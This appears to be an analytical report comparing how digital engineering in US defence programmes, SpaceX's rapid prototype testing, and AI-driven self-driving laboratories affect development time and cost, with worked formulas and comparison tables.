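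In May 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that digital engineering saved about 20% in time and cost across whole programmes. He told reporters that this was his "best feel" after trying to get reasonable data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A 20% cut in duration is a speed-up of 1.25 times, and would take 2.4 years off a 12-year programme. Kendall's estimate carries some weight because he was a buyer with a view across many programmes, but he offered no calculation. He called the method "over-hyped" but accepted that it was useful. Models that engineers once had to reconcile partly by hand could now exchange data, and government staff could look directly at a bidder's design instead of waiting for documents. He also worried that engineers would spend the saved time on more rounds of design, because they are never completely happy with the result.

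Kendall did not think that digital engineering would greatly reduce testing. He said that engineers can trust their models for a small improvement on an existing system, but that a radically different design needs at least as much real testing as before, because nobody has the data to show that the models are right. He recalled companies telling the Pentagon during the design of the F-35 fighter that they were good enough to do without tests, which was not true. By his reasoning, simulation should save more time on a chip-making tool that modifies a proven one than on a tool that relies on new physics.

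Contractors report larger gains but give less detail. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*, a Northrop Grumman director said his company had used digital methods on 140 programmes. He said rework was falling and manufacturing hours had dropped dramatically in an "apples-to-apples comparison", but gave no percentages. Boeing says digital engineering halved the time for software development and verification on the T-7A, but the aircraft's flight-control software is years late. The builder of the Navy's Ford-class aircraft carriers projected that labour on the fourth ship would cost 22% less than on the first, partly because of digital shipbuilding, though shipyards usually need less labour for later ships of a class anyway.

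The Defense Science Board collected many such figures but said it had not validated them. Its summary lists time reductions of "20% to 400%", but a reduction cannot exceed 100%, so the upper figure is presumably a mislabelled speed-up. The board also compared the T-7A with 37 major programmes. Their median time from programme start to operational testing was eight years, against about five for the T-7A. The T-7A had not begun operational testing, so the five years must have come from its schedule. Most of its developmental testing is now due to end in April 2028, nine and a half years after the contract. Unless operational testing starts well before then, the T-7A will be slower than the median programme.

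### Two stealth aircraft and two late missiles

Some programmes have gone better than the T-7A. Advocates most often mention the B-21, a stealth bomber that Northrop designed with extensive use of digital models. The Defense Science Board quotes the head of the company's aircraft division as saying in 2022 that removing risk digitally "cuts years out of the overall development program". The B-21 first flew in November 2023, eight years after the Air Force awarded the contract. Its predecessor, the B-2, took slightly less time to get from contract to first flight in the 1980s.

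That comparison is slightly unfair to Northrop, which built the first B-21 on its production line with production tools. The company may save time after the first flight, when other programmes have to turn a prototype into something a factory can make. The T-7A's early prototypes show how long that can take. But the claim that digital methods saved years will be hard to check while much of the B-21's schedule remains secret.

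Boeing's F-47 fighter is at an earlier stage. Stassis (2026), in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*, reported in July that the programme had entered its engineering and manufacturing phase. Boeing won the contract in March 2025, so a flight in 2028 would come about three years later, which is quick for an advanced fighter. But design work began before the contract. Government engineers were already working in the bidders' design databases when Kendall visited the programme office, before his remarks in May 2023, so a 2028 flight would come at least four and a half years after that work began. Kendall thought this shared access was helping because it reduced misunderstandings. The F-47 is good evidence that digital engineering can help a customer and its suppliers agree on a design, but it has yet to go through the flight tests in which the T-7A had problems.

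Developers of the Air Force's new nuclear missile, Sentinel, also used digital engineering early on, exploring "six billion iterations" of the design to find the best balance between cost and performance. In July 2024, however, the Pentagon said the programme's estimated cost had risen 81% to about $141 billion and that it would be several years late. Most of the extra cost came from the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them, not from the missile. The search may well have found a good missile design, but construction then determined the schedule.

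A hypersonic cruise missile programme is a more direct test, because it is one of the seven whose digital thread meets GAO's standard. The thread stores manufacturing data for every part with a serial number and takes in simulations from a single detailed model. Even so, the programme has delayed the end of its prototype phase by at least a year. GAO attributes such delays to technologies that were not ready when development began. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Kendall had used hypersonic weapons as his example of the limits of digital design, because engineers attempting something new still have to build and test it.

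The programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber is weaker evidence against the method. Supporters at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace policy group, argued that a digital twin of the wing could speed up the work. The Air Force now expects an initial capability 14 years after the programme began. However, GAO says the programme could still use digital engineering much more fully, so the 14-year timeline does not reflect a thorough trial.

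### Mature technology, modest requirements and money

A programme that uses good software may finish early for other reasons. The maturity of its technology seems to matter most. The Pentagon rates technology on a nine-point scale, and GAO generally considers it mature at level seven, when engineers have shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's rapid-development route, which is meant to take five years, started with technology below that level. GAO found that such programmes often could not deliver anything usable in time.

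The F-15EX fighter entered the same route with all its critical technologies at level seven or above, and reached full-rate production within five years. The 12-year average is at least 2.4 times as long, a ratio nearly twice Kendall's 1.25. However, the five-year and 12-year figures have different end points, and the average includes ships and entirely new aircraft, whereas the F-15EX is the latest version of a jet that first flew in 1972. It was fast because its engineers reused a proven airframe, so most of the hard testing was already done, whatever software they used.

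Lower requirements can also save time. GAO recommends that programmes first deliver a version with only the essential capabilities and improve it later. A third of the 48 programmes did this or planned to. Such a version should arrive sooner even without digital engineering, because there is less to design and test. If the programme has a digital twin, its managers may credit the twin for the time saved. The Air Force's decision to accept a less capable T-7A at first, for example, did not result from better models.

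Differences in funding and staffing also complicate the comparison. Digital twins need early spending on software, data systems and specialists, so well-funded programmes are more likely to have them. Those programmes are also less likely to stop for lack of parts or people. Of the 48 programmes, 37 reported staff cuts, and one lost 38% of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them. Management, rather than digital models, may also explain some of the B-21's progress. The Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office, which runs the B-21, concentrates on a small number of often highly classified projects. Even the Mitchell Institute's analysts, who favour digital engineering, say that the office moves quickly but that its approach would not work across the whole Air Force.

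These factors mostly make digital engineering look better than it is, but bias can also make it look worse. Engineers have the most reason to build elaborate models when a system is complicated and hard to test, and such systems take longer to develop with any method. The submarine among GAO's four digital-twin programmes will almost certainly take longer than the F-15EX did, even if its digital twin saves several years.

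To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare programmes with similar technology, requirements and budgets but different digital tools. Pentagon policy may make this possible, because programmes that began after 21 December 2023 must use digital engineering unless the official in charge grants an exception, while older ones may choose. Comparing programmes that started shortly before and after that date would reduce the bias from well-funded teams choosing the best tools. But if the newer programmes take the current average time, they will not deliver until about 2036. The wider reform of weapons buying that the Pentagon began in November 2025 would also complicate the comparison, because it will affect the newer programmes earlier in their development.

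## Repeated building and testing at SpaceX

While digital engineers look for faults in models, SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk founded in 2002, relies more on finding them in hardware. Its engineers build a rough version early, test it until something breaks, and put the fix into the next one, which is often already under construction. SpaceX used this method to develop the Falcon 9 rocket very cheaply and fairly fast, but Starship, its much larger successor, has taken about as long to develop as NASA's giant rocket.

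### When breaking prototypes saves time

The method worked best in a series of landing tests. According to Wikipedia's *SpaceX Starship development*, a full-scale Starship prototype first flew on 9 December 2020. It crashed on landing. Three more attempts failed before a prototype landed intact in May 2021, so SpaceX made five flights in 21 weeks. These prototypes were steel shells with three engines and no cargo, which made them cheap enough to lose, and SpaceX had several under construction at once. It abandoned three others without flying them because its engineers had already improved the design.

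SpaceX also makes most of its parts itself. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told a committee of Congress that its designers work a few steps away from the people who build the parts, and that after a failure they can look for the cause without first negotiating with subcontractors (*Statement of Gwynne Shotwell*, 2011). Her example was the failed third flight of the Falcon 1, SpaceX's first and smallest rocket, in August 2008. Engineers found the cause within a day. The engine had kept pushing slightly after shutdown, so the first stage bumped into the second just after they separated. They fixed this by waiting a few seconds longer before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit. Shotwell put the gap between the flights at under seven weeks, though the launch dates are eight weeks apart.

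The earlier Falcon 1 failures took much longer to fix. A year passed between the first and second flights, and more than 16 months between the second and third. The company, rocket and approach were the same, but these fixes involved more than changing a timer.

SpaceX also gets extra tests out of each launch. The first stage of a Falcon 9 has nine engines of the same type, so every flight tests nine copies. To learn how to land that stage, the company first flew a low-altitude test vehicle called Grasshopper, as BGR's *Why SpaceX Treats Its Rocket Launches Like Software Updates* describes. SpaceX then practised with boosters that had just launched customers' satellites. A failed landing cost it little, because the customer had already paid for the flight and other companies let such boosters fall into the sea anyway. After several failures, a booster landed successfully in December 2015.

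Breaking prototypes on purpose increases the number of build-test loops, so it saves time only if each loop is short or the loops overlap a lot. Let *b* be the time to build a prototype, *t* the time to test it, including any wait for permission, and *a* the time to analyse the result and change the design. Suppose that *k* faults will show up only when engineers test the whole machine, that each test exposes one of them, and that engineers work out the cause of a failure with probability *p*. If they don't, the same fault destroys another prototype. The last test is the successful one, so the expected total time is

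$$T = \left(\frac{k}{p} + 1\right)(b + t + a) - O$$

where *O* is again the overlap between loops. The table compares two hypothetical teams with no overlap. The careful team uses long analysis to remove all but two of six faults before testing. The fast team leaves all six for the tests to find.

| Case | Months per loop | Expected loops | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 12 | 3 | 36 |
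| Fast team | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Fast team, but a prototype takes four months longer to build | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Fast team, but a test takes four months longer | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Fast team, but half the failures remain unexplained | 3 | 13 | 39 |

The fast team is quicker than the careful team in only one of its four cases, when prototypes are quick to build, tests are quick to run and failures reveal their causes. If any one of these conditions is missing, the fast team is slower.

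Low cost matters because it lets a team start the next prototype before it has finished with the last. Suppose each prototype takes five months to build, as in the third row of the table, but the team can afford to start a new one every two months. Each of the six overlaps is then five months long, and the total falls from 49 months to 19. The team has two or three prototypes under construction at any time. When it learns what went wrong with one, the next is already finished and the one after that is more than half built, so it must modify them or throw them away. A company can afford to do that with steel shells, but hardly with machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

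Changing the design between units also makes qualification harder, because a customer's approval of one version doesn't cover the next. Before letting astronauts fly on the Falcon 9, NASA wanted SpaceX to launch it seven times without significant changes.

### How long the Falcon 9 took

Shotwell told Congress that SpaceX took the Falcon 9 from a blank sheet to its first launch in four and a half years, for about $300 million. The rocket reached orbit on that launch, in June 2010. The other starting dates in this table are those of public announcements, approvals or contracts, so differences of a year or so mean little.

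| Rocket | Start | First flight | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas V (Lockheed Martin) | Air Force agreement, October 1998 | August 2002 | 3.8 |
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | Blank sheet, about the end of 2005 | June 2010 | 4.5 |
| Antares (Orbital Sciences) | NASA agreement, February 2008 | April 2013 | 5.2 |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | Announcement, September 2016 | January 2025 | 8.3 |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | Announcement, April 2015 | January 2024 | 8.7 |
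| Ariane 6 (ArianeGroup) | Approval by European ministers, December 2014 | July 2024 | 9.6 |

The other five rockets took an average of 7.1 years to reach first flight, so the Falcon 9 was about 1.6 times as fast. Compared with the three newest rockets, it was about twice as fast. But the Atlas V was faster than the Falcon 9, and its makers did not fly and crash a series of prototypes.

Engines probably explain more of these differences than the method does. The Atlas V used a Russian engine that had already flown on its predecessor. The Vulcan and the New Glenn both had to wait for the same new engine from Blue Origin. SpaceX had already developed the Falcon 9's Merlin engine for the Falcon 1. Counted from the company's founding, the Falcon 9 took eight years and the speed-up disappears. SpaceX did develop the engine quickly, though. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022)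 reports that it built its first Merlin within three years, when a new rocket engine had previously taken at least seven.

First flight is also an early endpoint for measuring development time. SpaceX did not begin regular cargo deliveries to the International Space Station until October 2012, nearly seven years after it started designing from scratch.

The Antares is the most useful comparison because NASA supported both rockets through the same programme, which paid companies fixed amounts for reaching milestones. Orbital Sciences bought its main engines and much of its first stage from suppliers in the former Soviet Union, and it reached the space station about as quickly as SpaceX, which built and tested its own. Orbital took 5.6 years from its NASA agreement to its first arrival, and SpaceX took 5.8. SpaceX did more in that time, designing its own engines and a capsule that could bring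 cargo back to Earth.

### NASA's estimates of what it should have cost

SpaceX's cost savings are better documented than its time savings. In 2010, NASA used a cost model based on past projects to estimate what the Falcon 9 would have cost to develop by other methods. After its staff visited SpaceX, NASA published revised estimates in *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). The last two columns of the table show each estimate divided by the $300 million development cost that SpaceX reported and NASA verified.

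| | Commercial approach | Traditional NASA approach | Commercial ratio | Traditional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $1,695 million | $3,977 million | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Revised estimate | $443 million | $1,383 million | 1.5 | 4.6 |

People usually quote the first pair of estimates, which NASA later revised because some of the inputs were wrong. It had counted part of the weight of the rocket's structure as electronics, and had not known how much SpaceX was reusing from the Falcon 1 or buying off the shelf. The revised estimates are lower even though they include two test rockets instead of one.

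The two revised estimates also cover different things. The traditional estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for the unexpected, all of which the $443 million commercial estimate leaves out. These items account for about half of the gap between the two. Without them, the traditional estimate would be about $900 million, or twice the commercial one.

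The remaining factor of two comes from the assumptions NASA's analysts entered into the model. For the commercial estimate, they assumed no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management. For the traditional estimate, they assumed the opposite. So $443 million is roughly what the model predicts for a company run like SpaceX. If SpaceX's cost includes the $90 million it spent on the Falcon 1, that prediction is only 14% too high. The traditional estimate is still 3.5 times the actual cost. That is a large saving, but much smaller than the thirteenfold saving the first estimate implied.

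NASA made no detailed analysis of why SpaceX spent less. SpaceX credited a small workforce, few layers of management, well-used facilities and doing most work in-house, but did not list repeated testing. It estimated that every dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor would end up costing three to five dollars because of overheads and profit. The reasons for the lower spending were difficult to determine and might have nothing to do with the development approach, according to NASA's 2010 report, which Zapata quotes in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

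These factors could lower cost without saving time. For example, a team half the size that takes just as long costs half as much. NASA's estimates do not depend on a schedule, so the ratios in the table don't measure how much sooner the rocket flew.

Zapata, who worked as a cost analyst at NASA, also compared the cost of delivering cargo. By June 2017, NASA had paid about $89,000 per kilogram for cargo on SpaceX's flights, about a third of the $272,000 it paid on the Space Shuttle. By his figures, development costs differed much less between SpaceX and Orbital. In 2017 dollars, the Falcon 9 and its cargo capsule cost about $1.02 billion to develop, while Orbital's rocket and cargo craft cost $1.19 billion, including money from the state of Virginia. Both companies worked under NASA's fixed payments and light oversight, which suggests that these terms produced a good part of the saving.

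But the form of the contract can't explain everything. The Space Review points out that other companies on fixed-price contracts have not matched SpaceX's results. In September 2014, NASA hired both SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts. SpaceX first did so 5.7 years later, in May 2020. Boeing took 9.7 years, and its capsule had thruster trouble and returned without its crew. SpaceX was 1.7 times as fast under a similar contract, although it started with a cargo capsule that had already flown.

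### A comparison of 203 missions

Ansar and Flyvbjerg made the broadest comparison, covering 181 missions that NASA managed between 1963 and 2019 and 22 that SpaceX carried out between 2002 and 2021. They measured the time each mission took from the final investment decision or contract signing to the first successful launch. NASA's missions took 82.3 months on average and SpaceX's took 49.2. SpaceX was therefore 1.67 times as fast, which they describe as nearly twice as fast. A statistical test showed that chance would very rarely produce such a difference.

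The difference is real, but it probably overstates what SpaceX's way of working achieved, partly because the projects were timed from different points. Timing usually started when NASA decided to go ahead with a project, and when a customer signed a contract with SpaceX, by which time the company might have been working on the rocket for years. Ansar and Flyvbjerg admit that this probably favours SpaceX in their cost results. On speed, they argue that their measure understates SpaceX's advantage because it leaves out planning before the decision to go ahead. That is fair for NASA's long planning, but the measure can also leave out engineering that SpaceX did before it had a customer.

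The products differ too. One of their main examples of NASA's slowness is the Mars Observer, a probe that took 17 years to plan and develop, and that NASA lost contact with just before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. SpaceX's contracts were often to launch spacecraft built by others. As the Falcon 9 matured, SpaceX's times fell towards two years, as one would expect if more and more of the contracts were for launches on an existing rocket.

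The paper also misdates the first successful launch of the Falcon 1. Its text gives March 2006, but its timeline correctly lists that launch as a failure. The rocket first succeeded two and a half years later. With only 22 SpaceX missions, a few errors of this size would noticeably change the average.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's speed to what they call a platform strategy, in which a company develops one design that it can repeat and extend instead of starting over for each mission. In their view, companies reach such a design through experiments and failures. Their data cannot separate the effect of repeated testing from the effects of reusing finished rockets, making parts in-house or working under a fixed price.

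Their results on schedules are more useful for forecasting. All 15 SpaceX missions with schedule data finished late, by 40% on average. NASA's were 57% late, but the difference was not statistically significant. So SpaceX was faster than NASA, but its planned dates were not clearly more reliable. For example, in 2011 Shotwell expected the Falcon Heavy, essentially three Falcon 9 boosters side by side, to launch in 2013, but it did not fly until February 2018.

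### Starship

Starship is a harder test of the method. It is the largest rocket anyone has flown, and SpaceX wants to recover and reuse both of its stages, the Super Heavy booster and the upper stage, which is also called Starship. The launch tower is meant to catch each stage with two mechanical arms. The company first described a rocket of this capability in 2005. Musk presented a detailed design in September 2016, and SpaceX switched the design from carbon fibre to stainless steel in late 2018. A test vehicle called Starhopper flew in July 2019.

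| Milestone | Date announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First orbit | Early 2020 (announced in 2019) | September 2026 |
| Cargo landing on Mars | 2022 (announced in 2017) | Not yet attempted |
| Private flight around the Moon | 2023 (announced in 2018) | The customer cancelled in 2024 |
| Moon landing with NASA astronauts | 2024 (plan in 2021) | Not yet attempted |

On 28 September 2019, Musk said that he wanted Starship to reach orbit in less than six months. It did so exactly seven years later. Part of the delay was deliberate, because from March 2024 SpaceX flew the ship at almost orbital speed on paths that would bring it down safely even if its engines failed to restart. But those flights began four and a half years after Musk stated his six-month goal.

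SpaceX's loops also became longer. The landing prototypes had flown about every five weeks, but nearly two years passed between the successful landing in May 2021 and the whole rocket's first flight in April 2023. In that time SpaceX had to build a launch site, and regulators had to complete an environmental review. The first launch tore up the concrete under the pad. From that flight to the fifteenth, in November 2026, the average gap was about three months. That is very quick for such a large rocket, but each test now used as many as 39 engines, needed a licence and could damage the launch site. In June 2025 a ship exploded on the ground and wrecked the test stand, which reduced SpaceX's capacity for further tests.

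Meanwhile, SpaceX kept changing the design. It has built three main versions of both Starship's Raptor engine and the ship itself. According to the company, the third engine produces about 280 tonnes of thrust, compared with 185 for the first, and weighs about a quarter less. When the second version of the ship appeared in January 2025, SpaceX lost the ship on three flights in a row. A new version improves the rocket but introduces new faults, so the number of build-and-test loops depends on how often the engineers set more ambitious goals as well as on how fast they learn.

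R&D World argued after the 2025 failures that Starship's tests were not narrowing down the problem. One flight failed because of propellant mixing, another because the ship lost control of its orientation, and the explosion on the ground began with a pressure vessel, much like one that destroyed a Falcon 9 in 2016. The article compared Starship to the Soviet N1 moon rocket, which failed four times for different reasons and never reached orbit. It contrasted Starship with the American Saturn V, which was thoroughly tested on the ground and then flew 13 times without such a loss.

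The different causes are less damning than this suggests, because they presumably mean that the engineers had fixed the earlier faults. The next two flights, in August and October 2025, met most of their goals. In the formula above, *p* was high but *k* was large. The failures do show that flight tests give little warning of how many faults remain. The pressure vessel failure supports the critics better, because SpaceX had met a similar problem before. But the Saturn V's ground tests were extremely expensive. Ansar and Flyvbjerg put the rocket's development at roughly $60 billion in today's money.

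Starship's results in 2026 were mixed but much better than before. Flight 14, in September, reached orbit and released 26 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, but SpaceX cut it short because an engine had shut down early during the climb (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). On Flight 15, which began on 13 November, SpaceX planned to catch both stages for the first time. It had caught the booster on three earlier flights (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026), but this time it gave up the attempt for safety reasons and sent the booster into the sea, where it was lost. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) attributes the change to low fuel, which ended the booster's return burn early. The ship released another 26 satellites, and the tower caught it the next day after a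 22.5-hour flight (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

SpaceX has recovered each stage of Starship, but never both on the same flight. The rocket carries useful cargo, but only for SpaceX itself, which can accept risks that most customers would refuse.

Starship took ten years to go from Musk's 2016 presentation to its first orbit, or just under eight from the switch to steel. NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket begun in 2011 and much criticized for its delays, reached orbit after about 11 years. Starship's development was therefore 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. The comparison is imperfect, because NASA's rocket used engines and boosters from the Space Shuttle and throws them away, whereas SpaceX developed new engines and a way to reuse them. The Saturn V took less than six years from approval to its first flight in 1967, but its program had far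 more money and the rocket did not have to land.

### What simulation and AI contributed

SpaceX also uses simulation. Its engineers have presented software for simulating combustion inside the Raptor engine, and the Falcon 9 lands with the help of a program that repeatedly calculates the best path to the ground. Shotwell testified that engineers would normally have used simulation alone to approve the software that guides the Dragon cargo capsule to the space station. At NASA's request, they added tests with real sensors, partly to see whether nearby parts of the capsule would interfere with the sensors.

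Another of these extra tests heated and cooled Dragon's components in a vacuum chamber. Shotwell cited a study by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes. The study found that such tests exposed 43% more hidden defects than heating and cooling without a vacuum and testing units separately. This supports physical testing, but it does not show how long the tests took.

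No published evidence shows how much time simulation saved SpaceX, or that machine learning shortened the development of either rocket. SpaceX designed the Falcon 9 before today's AI existed, so the company's record is evidence about fast physical testing. AI could add to that speed mainly by shortening the analysis after each test or by catching faults before it. In the hypothetical fast team's three-month loop, analysis and redesign might take half the time, or about six weeks. If AI made that work ten times faster, the loop would take 1.65 months, making it 1.8 times as fast. A seven-month loop with the same six weeks of analysis and redesign would become only 1.2 times as fast.

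### Whether other companies get the same result

GAO's *Leading Practices* (2023) is the best source on whether the method works elsewhere. GAO interviewed 14 companies that develop products combining hardware and software, including SpaceX, Microsoft, Nvidia, Siemens, Volkswagen's American arm and the truck maker Volvo Group. All 14 work in repeated rounds of design, testing and production. They start with a general need instead of a fixed list of requirements, test early versions with users, and first release a product with only the essential features, which GAO also advises the Pentagon to do.

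Danfoss, a Danish maker of industrial drives, valves and hydraulic parts, was the only company in the study to give a before-and-after figure for its development time. It said it had cut its average time to market, measured from after the initial business case to delivery, from over 35 months in 2017 to under 20 in 2021, a speed-up of at least 1.75 times. Danfoss also said that with a digital twin, a team can test 500 designs in the time it once needed for five. A hundredfold speed-up in one activity thus accompanied a less than twofold speed-up in the whole project, about what Amdahl's law would predict. GAO does not say whether Danfoss's projects became simpler over those four years.

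These companies save some time by postponing or dropping features that threaten the delivery date. Once the hardware is good enough, they stop changing it and add functions later through software. This works for a phone or a car, but less well if the customer is buying the machine for the one capability that is late.

GAO's examples also show where simulation falls short. Microsoft tested the parts of its Surface Duo separately, but hinge problems appeared only when the company dropped the assembled product. Nvidia teaches its engineers not to trust a simulator until they have compared it repeatedly with the real thing. Danfoss, however, simulated an electric drive overloading until it exploded, which let engineers find the weak point without destroying a prototype. The companies used simulation to reduce the number of physical prototypes, but they still built some.

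The study cannot show that the method causes success, because GAO chose companies that already ranked highly for innovation and were financially strong, and did not look at companies that had used the same practices and failed. The evidence comes from interviews, and each company checked GAO's summary of its own practices. SpaceX is on the list, but the report gives no example from it. None of the 14 companies makes chip equipment, although Nvidia and the chipmaker onsemi both depend on it.

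An earlier report in the series, GAO's *Leading Practices* of March 2022, shows how much development time depends on the product. Of two companies that GAO considered leading, IBM typically needed five months to develop cloud software, while the drug company Merck could need more than seven years for a medicine. Government programmes also face limits that these companies don't, such as having to commit budgets years in advance. GAO (2024) has suggested that the Pentagon run a pilot programme to find out how well repeated design and testing works for weapons.

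## Automated laboratories and the search for new materials

SpaceX needs weeks or months to build and fly another prototype, but a chemist can often make and measure a new sample in a day. Materials research has therefore given software many chances to choose a physical experiment and use the result to choose the next one. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. These laboratories have typically reached a target with about a sixth of the experiments needed by a simple reference method, usually random choice. Nobody has yet shown that they bring a new material to market sooner.

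### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving laboratory into three parts: automated instruments, an AI planner, and software that schedules the work and stores the data. Most planners use Bayesian optimisation, which repeats a cycle of predicting results, choosing the next experiment, running it and updating the model.

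Suppose that a laboratory wants a metal film that conducts electricity as well as possible, and can vary the film's composition and the temperature at which it forms. A statistical model first uses the results so far to predict the conductivity of each untested film, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule then picks the next film to make. One common rule gives each film the score

$$\text{score} = \mu + \kappa\sigma$$

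where μ is the predicted conductivity, σ is the uncertainty and κ is a number the researchers choose. If the model predicts 70 ± 2 for film A, 64 ± 12 for film B and 45 ± 15 for film C, and κ is 1, the scores are 72, 76 and 60. The laboratory makes film B, although film A has the best prediction, because B might turn out much better. With κ at zero it would make film A, and might never try anything unfamiliar.

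Robots then mix the ingredients, form the film, heat it and measure it. If film B reaches only 58, the model's predictions for similar films become lower and less uncertain, and the next cycle begins.

The method saves the most experiments when there are many variables. Testing every combination of three settings for each of six variables would take 729 (3⁶) experiments. In *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) describe how their laboratory improved a carbon dioxide reactor with six variables in fewer than 40 experiments. People still choose the problem, set the range of each variable and keep the machines working. The title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, refers to this maintenance.

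### How many experiments the software saves

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, compare search methods with two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a result, divided by the number the tested method needs. The enhancement factor is the tested method's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference method's best result after the same number:

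$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}(y)}{n_{\text{new}}(y)} \qquad\qquad EF = \frac{y_{\text{new}}(n)}{y_{\text{ref}}(n)}$$

Here *y* is the result and *n* the number of experiments. The reference is often random choice, because its typical performance is easy to calculate. If a share *F* of all possible films falls short of the target, the chance that *n* random films all fall short is $F^n$. A random search therefore has an even chance of success after

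$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln F}$$

experiments. Suppose that only the best 1% of films meet the target, so that *F* is 0.99. The random search then needs 69 experiments. If the self-driving laboratory needs 12, its acceleration factor is 69/12, or 5.75. After 12 random experiments, the best film would typically be better than 94% of all possible films. If that film has a conductivity of 80 and the self-driving laboratory's best has 100, the enhancement factor is 1.25.

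An easier target usually lowers the same laboratory's acceleration factor. A random search needs only seven experiments to find a film in the best 10%, so a laboratory that needs five has an acceleration factor of 1.4. A single reported factor therefore depends partly on the target the researchers chose.

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which about 40% compared their method with another. Their final set of 42 studies contained 63 comparisons. The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100, while enhancement factors for the measured property were between 1 and 2. The advantage peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because a random search eventually finds good samples too.

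Most of these comparisons did not involve two sets of physical experiments. Researchers usually replayed the search on a table of old results, which is cheaper but limits the algorithm to samples that somebody has already made. Adesiji and colleagues list 33 acceleration factors individually, and only seven come from new physical experiments. Grouping the 33 by reference method and by number of variables gives these medians:

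| Group | Factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 6 | 1.3–100 |
| Compared with random choice | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Compared with a grid or similar evenly spread samples | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Compared with another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Compared with human choice | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One to three variables | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3–25 |
| Four variables | 13 | 10 | 1.4–100 |
| Five to ten variables | 13 | 7.4 | 2–61 |

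Adesiji and colleagues conclude that acceleration tends to grow with the number of variables. This makes sense because each extra variable multiplies the number of poor combinations that a random search can try. In the table, however, the median rises only up to four variables, and there are too few cases to draw much from the difference between four and more than four.

The reference method seems to matter more. Self-driving laboratories look especially fast when compared with a grid search, partly because a grid has to cover the whole range before it gives a balanced picture. One project compared a self-driving laboratory's search for tough 3D-printed structures with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The acceleration factor was 18 if the target was the best result from the grid and 56 if it was the best result from the algorithm.

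Some of the largest acceleration factors also leave out work that the algorithm depended on. A laboratory that made light-emitting nanocrystals first tested 150 evenly spread samples, then beat the best of them after four more cycles. Its reported factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by four, but the model had learned from those 150 samples, and counting them removes almost all of the acceleration. The record factor of 100 comes from a simulated search in which the algorithm did as well in 100 steps as random choice did in 10,000, which is more random experiments than any laboratory would run.

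A company deciding whether to buy such a system would want to know how it compares with the company's own scientists, but there are very few comparisons with people. In one, where temperature was the only variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best setting and the algorithm needed ten. In the other, a study of battery electrolytes, human choice needed 1.3 times as many experiments as random choice, which needed six times as many as an algorithm. If both electrolyte comparisons used the same target, the algorithm might have been about eight times as efficient as the humans.

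In the most informative contest, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm competed to improve the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could draw on their knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. So the algorithm helps most in long searches with many variables, and least when an engineer already has a good idea of where to look.

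A search algorithm that doesn't suit the goal can also be slower than choosing experiments at random. Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the Acceleration of Materials Discovery by Sequential Learning*, replayed searches on four sets of 2,121 catalysts. The best methods needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random choice, but some poorly suited ones were substantially slower.

### Fewer experiments and faster experiments

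The acceleration factor counts experiments, not days. Researchers at North Carolina State University have proposed reporting the time per experiment separately from the efficiency of the search, as NC State's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* explains. If *B* is the time it takes to build and prepare the laboratory, *n* the number of experiments and τ the time for each, the search takes

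$$T = B + n\tau$$

Software reduces the number of experiments, *n*, and robots reduce the time each one takes, τ. Brown and colleagues report that automation made their work on reactor electrodes three times as fast as manual work. They also mention a laboratory for growing carbon nanotubes that ran experiments up to 100 times as fast as conventional methods. The two reductions multiply. A search of 60 one-day experiments takes 60 days. An acceleration factor of 6 would cut the number of experiments to ten, and machines three times as fast would cut each one to eight hours, so the search would take 3.3 days and be 18 times as fast.

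That speed-up leaves out *B*, which can be long. Brown and colleagues warn that a research group will spend years building or buying its system. If that takes two years, a laboratory that saves 57 days on each search must complete 13 searches before it saves any time overall. Research priorities may change before then, so Brown and colleagues recommend machines that researchers can easily rearrange for a different problem.

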